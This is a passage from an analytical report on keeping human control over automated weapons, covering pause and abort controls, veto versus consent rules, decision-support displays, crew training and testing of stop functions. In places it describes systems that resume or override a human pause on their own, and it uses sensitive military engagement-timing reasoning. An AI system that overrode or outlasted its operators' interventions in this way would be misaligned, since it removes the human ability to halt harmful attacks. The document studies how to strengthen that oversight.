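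No single measure is likely to help much. The earlier formula used invented values of 0.5 for having enough time, 0.4 for having evidence that reveals the mistake and 0.5 for acting on it, so the operator caught 10 per cent of errors. Raising any one of these values to 0.8 increases the share to 16 or 20 per cent, while raising all three to 0.8 increases it to 51 per cent.

### A pause instead of a full stop

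Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that people often avoid emergency stops, even when they have doubts about a process, because restarting the system is slow and costly. His main example is the automatic braking system in trucks, which may brake needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch the system off and then forget to switch it back on. Herrmann proposes a button that suspends the system for a preset time, after which it resumes automatically and signals that it has resumed.

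He calls the general property *intervenability*, meaning that people can temporarily change what an automated process does without shutting it down. He describes six levels of intervention, ordered by how much planning they require. The first is a simple interruption. At higher levels, the user takes over the controls, changes a threshold for the case at hand or adjusts several connected processes at once. An operator with 18 seconds could probably manage only the first one or two levels.

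Herrmann presents no data. He cites no study showing that people avoid emergency stops, and he derived the six levels from theory. He acknowledges that nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind, and that laboratory tests are difficult because people intervene in rare situations that no one can anticipate. Researchers could create such situations by planting mistakes in a simulated air-defence task.

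Pausing the countdown gives the crew more time only if the system would otherwise have fired before it had to, because the missile keeps approaching during the pause. Suppose the imaginary warship's system fires after six seconds to leave time for a second shot, although it could wait 18 seconds. A crew that pauses the countdown gains up to 12 seconds but may lose the second shot.

Losing the second shot is a smaller loss than giving up the engagement, so the crew should need less doubt to pause than to abort. If shooting down a friendly jet is as bad as letting a missile through, an abort makes sense only when the track is more likely friendly than hostile. On the same assumption, if losing the second shot makes a real missile ten percentage points more likely to get through and the extra time reveals half of all mistakes, a pause is worthwhile when the chance that the track is friendly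 exceeds 17 per cent.

Automatic resumption is safer for a truck's braking system than for a weapon. The road becomes safer when the braking system comes back on, but a weapon that resumes by itself continues an attack that somebody had doubts about. If an operator pauses the countdown and it restarts while they are distracted by a radio call, they have in effect approved the attack. The Patriot launcher that fired as soon as it came off standby in 2003 had a similar flaw.

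Herrmann would also allow a system to end an intervention early if the intervention might lead to danger. A warship's computer would assess that danger using the same classification that the operator doubts, so it would be most likely to override the pause when it had wrongly classified a contact as hostile with high confidence.

A safer pause would let tracking continue but require a person's approval before the weapon fired. In a planned strike, a pause that nobody ended would become an abort. This rule is riskier in close defence, because a distracted crew could leave the ship unprotected. The console would at least have to show how much time was left to fire effectively and sound a warning before it ran out.

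### Consent when there is time for it

A weapon that can work under either veto or consent control does not have to use the same one for every target. It could ask for approval when the crew has time to decide, and fire by default only when they do not. A simple rule would require consent when

**veto window ≥ number of tracks × time needed to decide**

The operator in an earlier example needed 20 seconds to notice an alert, judge the track and press the button. The table applies the rule to that operator, with the same 32 seconds deducted for the last useful firing time, classification and delays.

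| Objects | Speed (metres a second) | First detected at | Veto window | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 600 | 18 km | None | Automatic in practice |
| One | 600 | 30 km | 18 s | Veto |
| One | 600 | 40 km | 35 s | Consent |
| Two | 600 | 40 km | 35 s | Veto |
| One | 300 | 12 km | 8 s | Veto |
| One | 250 | 30 km | 88 s | Consent |

The last two rows could be a cruise missile that appears over the horizon and a jet flying high enough for radar to detect it much earlier. The rule treats them differently based only on distance and speed, so it would still protect the jet if the computer had labelled it a missile. It would help less with a jet that was already low and close when the computer mislabelled it.

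Better information can also allow consent control in more cases. If a flight schedule on the screen cuts the decision time to 15 seconds, control over the single object at 30 km changes from veto to consent. Fifteen seconds is an average in this example, so a commander should use a time that nearly every crew can meet. Unlike a fixed five-second minimum, the rule depends on how many targets the crew has to judge.

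The hardest part is deciding what happens if nobody answers a request for approval. If the weapon fires when time runs out, the crew has only a veto, with more time to use it. If it doesn't fire, the ship may go undefended. The commander could decide beforehand to hold fire near an air corridor and to fire during a missile attack. This would fit *mission command*, the leadership style Hepworth and colleagues discuss, in which commanders set the purpose and the acceptable risk and leave local decisions to subordinates.

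Switching modes also has drawbacks. The Patriot director who caused the second shootdown was not thinking about which mode the batteries were in, and a system that changed modes by itself would make that mistake easier. The console should indicate the mode for each target and avoid changing it during an engagement. An enemy could also send cheap decoys to push the system into veto control while friendly jets were nearby. Developers would also have more to test. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's test director can require further tests of each new operating state, and a change in how a weapon moves between states may mean testing the whole system again.

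American doctrine seems to be moving towards veto control. According to a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new text describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That could be consistent with the doctrine if the official was describing only current systems.

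### What the Navy learned after the Vincennes

After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the US Navy responded with a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. In its early tests, even experienced officers periodically lost track of what was happening. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that officers confused similar track numbers, such as 7003 and 7033, and remembered aircraft as descending when they had been climbing. Some kept their first assessment of a threat throughout an exercise, whatever they learned later. The crew of the Vincennes had made comparable mistakes.

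The researchers built a set of displays to reduce these errors. One plotted a track's height and distance over time, so officers did not have to remember whether it was climbing. Another, called "Basis for Assessment", listed the evidence for and against the computer's assessment of a track, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment. For example, treating an aircraft as a threat might mean assuming that it carried a weapon, which an officer could then check by sending a friendly aircraft to look.

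Eight expert teams tested an early version in simulated peacekeeping missions with many ambiguous tracks and little time. Each team completed two scenarios with the new displays and two without.

| Measure | Result with the new displays |
|---|---|
| Important tracks identified early and midway | More |
| Important tracks identified late | About the same |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More |
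| Warnings to aircraft and use of targeting radar against them | No difference |
| Messages exchanging sensor data | Fewer |

These results are for the displays as a group. Morrison and colleagues did not have the resources to measure each display's effect separately, so nobody can tell from this experiment whether listing contrary evidence changed any decision. Officers said the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly and neutral aircraft. But they spent less time looking at it than at the displays of a track's current data, its history and the actions due next.

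The experiment's published results also do not include how often teams attacked the wrong aircraft or called off an attack. The clearest result is that officers defended themselves more promptly. That could save a ship, but it may also mean that operators respond faster to false threats.

Officers may have used the list less because it did not suit the way they think. In an earlier analysis that Morrison and colleagues cite, officers assessing a situation mostly matched what they saw to something familiar. Only 12 per cent of their exchanges of information involved building a new explanation, which is what a list of evidence for and against is meant to support. The officers also found the mostly textual displays harder to use. With 18 seconds to decide, a picture of a climbing aircraft may be more useful than a written reminder that climbing is inconsistent with an attack.

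A list cannot include evidence the ship does not have. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would have seen the missing reply to their identification signal as evidence that the object was hostile. The line "assumes the aircraft's transponder is working" might have made them doubt this, if the designers had thought to include it.

### Judging before seeing the machine's advice

Another way to weaken the influence of a machine's label is to have people form an opinion before seeing it. Herrmann suggests that employees first consider what they would decide. He expects this to make them more willing to reject a bad recommendation, but reports no experiment of his own to test it. The idea fits the evidence on anchoring, but people may also cling to their first opinion when the machine is right.

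A planning staff could, without much difficulty, have an analyst study images of a building and write down whether it was a military target before opening the software's assessment. If the analyst and the software disagreed, a second analyst would look at the images. This would take analysts' time, which a headquarters with a daily quota of targets might not want to give up.

Judging a track independently of the computer is harder during a countdown, because the alert itself shows that the system has classified the track as a possible threat. Concealing this would require alerts for ordinary aircraft too, and adding one for every suspected missile would double the operator's work. A crew could, however, classify distant tracks earlier, before the computer displays its labels.

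### Training, objections and blame

If every drill ends in a launch, a crew mainly learns to launch. Two of the 11 Patriot engagements in 2003 were against friendly aircraft, so a training course could start by making about one alarm in five false. The false alarms would need to have varied causes. Soldiers with rifles need similar practice in withholding fire.

Crews can do some of this training at sea. McCarthy, Johnston and Paris describe a self-paced tactical decision-making trainer from the Navy's programme. They link the emphasis on shipboard training to smaller budgets, smaller crews and more time overseas. A trainer like this could give operators many more false alarms than they would meet in a career. But the operators would know that each alarm was an exercise, and might become too ready to hold fire against a real missile.

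A second person could have the task of looking for reasons to stop. If the operator catches 10 per cent of mistakes and the second person independently catches 30 per cent, together they catch 37 per cent. The gain is smaller if both look at the same faulty track, so the second person should have a different source, such as flight schedules or the radio channel that friendly pilots use. In the airline survey, a prompt often preceded a go-around, which offers some support for this.

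Someone who objects to an attack also needs some power to delay it. If the officer who warned the captain of the Vincennes that the aircraft might be commercial had been able to impose a ten-second hold, the captain would have had to listen or overrule him. The main drawback is the lost time, and an objector who stopped too many justified attacks would soon lose the crew's trust. Like launch holds, this power suits planned strikes better than close air defence.

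Fear of punishment may still deter people from intervening. Herrmann argues that many employees will reject a machine's result only if their organisation protects or encourages that choice, and he wants supervisors to recognise people who intervene. An armed force could promise not to discipline anyone for an abort made in good faith on the information available, even if the target turned out to be hostile. It would still investigate carelessness, and it would need to review completed attacks as closely as aborted ones, because otherwise letting the machine continue would remain safer for an operator's career.

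Protecting operators from blame will not be enough to make an abort easy to use. Airline pilots continue most unstable approaches, even though few report being reprimanded for going around. A military promise not to punish aborts would also be hard to believe after a mistaken abort had let through a missile that killed part of the crew.

### Measuring whether the stop works

Testers should report how often crews stop the attacks they should stop, since a stop button shows only that crews can stop an attack. Current American rules partly cover this. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, requires testers to evaluate the user's ability to "recognize and react to unexpected DoD system behaviors" and to measure how quickly the system responds to the user and how often it performs unintended tasks. The department's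 guide *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) calls for tests of "calibrated trust", meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is.

The manual does not require separate counts of missed and false aborts, or set a maximum time to stop. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until suitable test procedures mature, so its rules do not yet cover a route planner that learns to avoid aborts or a language model that advises a commander to continue.

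Testing the machine and the operator separately will not show how well they work together. In simulations that counted bombs hit and both kinds of classification error, Singh (2025) found that performance depended on how people and AI shared the work, on the surroundings, and on the combination of the two. Enlarging the map at the same bomb density greatly changed how some arrangements performed relative to others. A stop control that works well on a screen with two tracks could therefore fail on a busier screen.

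Suppose two crews each face 200 simulated attacks, of which 20 are mistaken.

| Measure | First crew | Second crew |
|---|---|---|
| Missed aborts (of 20 mistaken attacks) | 6 | 6 |
| False aborts (of 180 sound attacks) | 9 | 126 |
| Typical time to stop | 11 s | 5 s |

The first crew stopped 70 per cent of the mistaken attacks but only 5 per cent of the sound ones. The second crew stopped 70 per cent of both, so it would have done as well by stopping attacks at random. A report that counted only missed aborts and speed would still rank the second crew higher. The first crew's six missed aborts need a closer look, because crews who ran out of time need a different remedy from crews who never suspected a mistake. Testers could tell the two cases apart by recording when someone first voiced a doubt, when the operator pressed the button and when the weapon stopped.

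Twenty mistaken attacks are too few for a precise result. The first crew's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48 to 85 per cent. To estimate it within about ten percentage points, testers would need around 80 mistaken attacks, or 800 attacks in total if one in ten were mistaken. They could shorten the test by making a larger share of the attacks mistaken, but crews that came to expect mistakes would probably catch more of them than they would in war.
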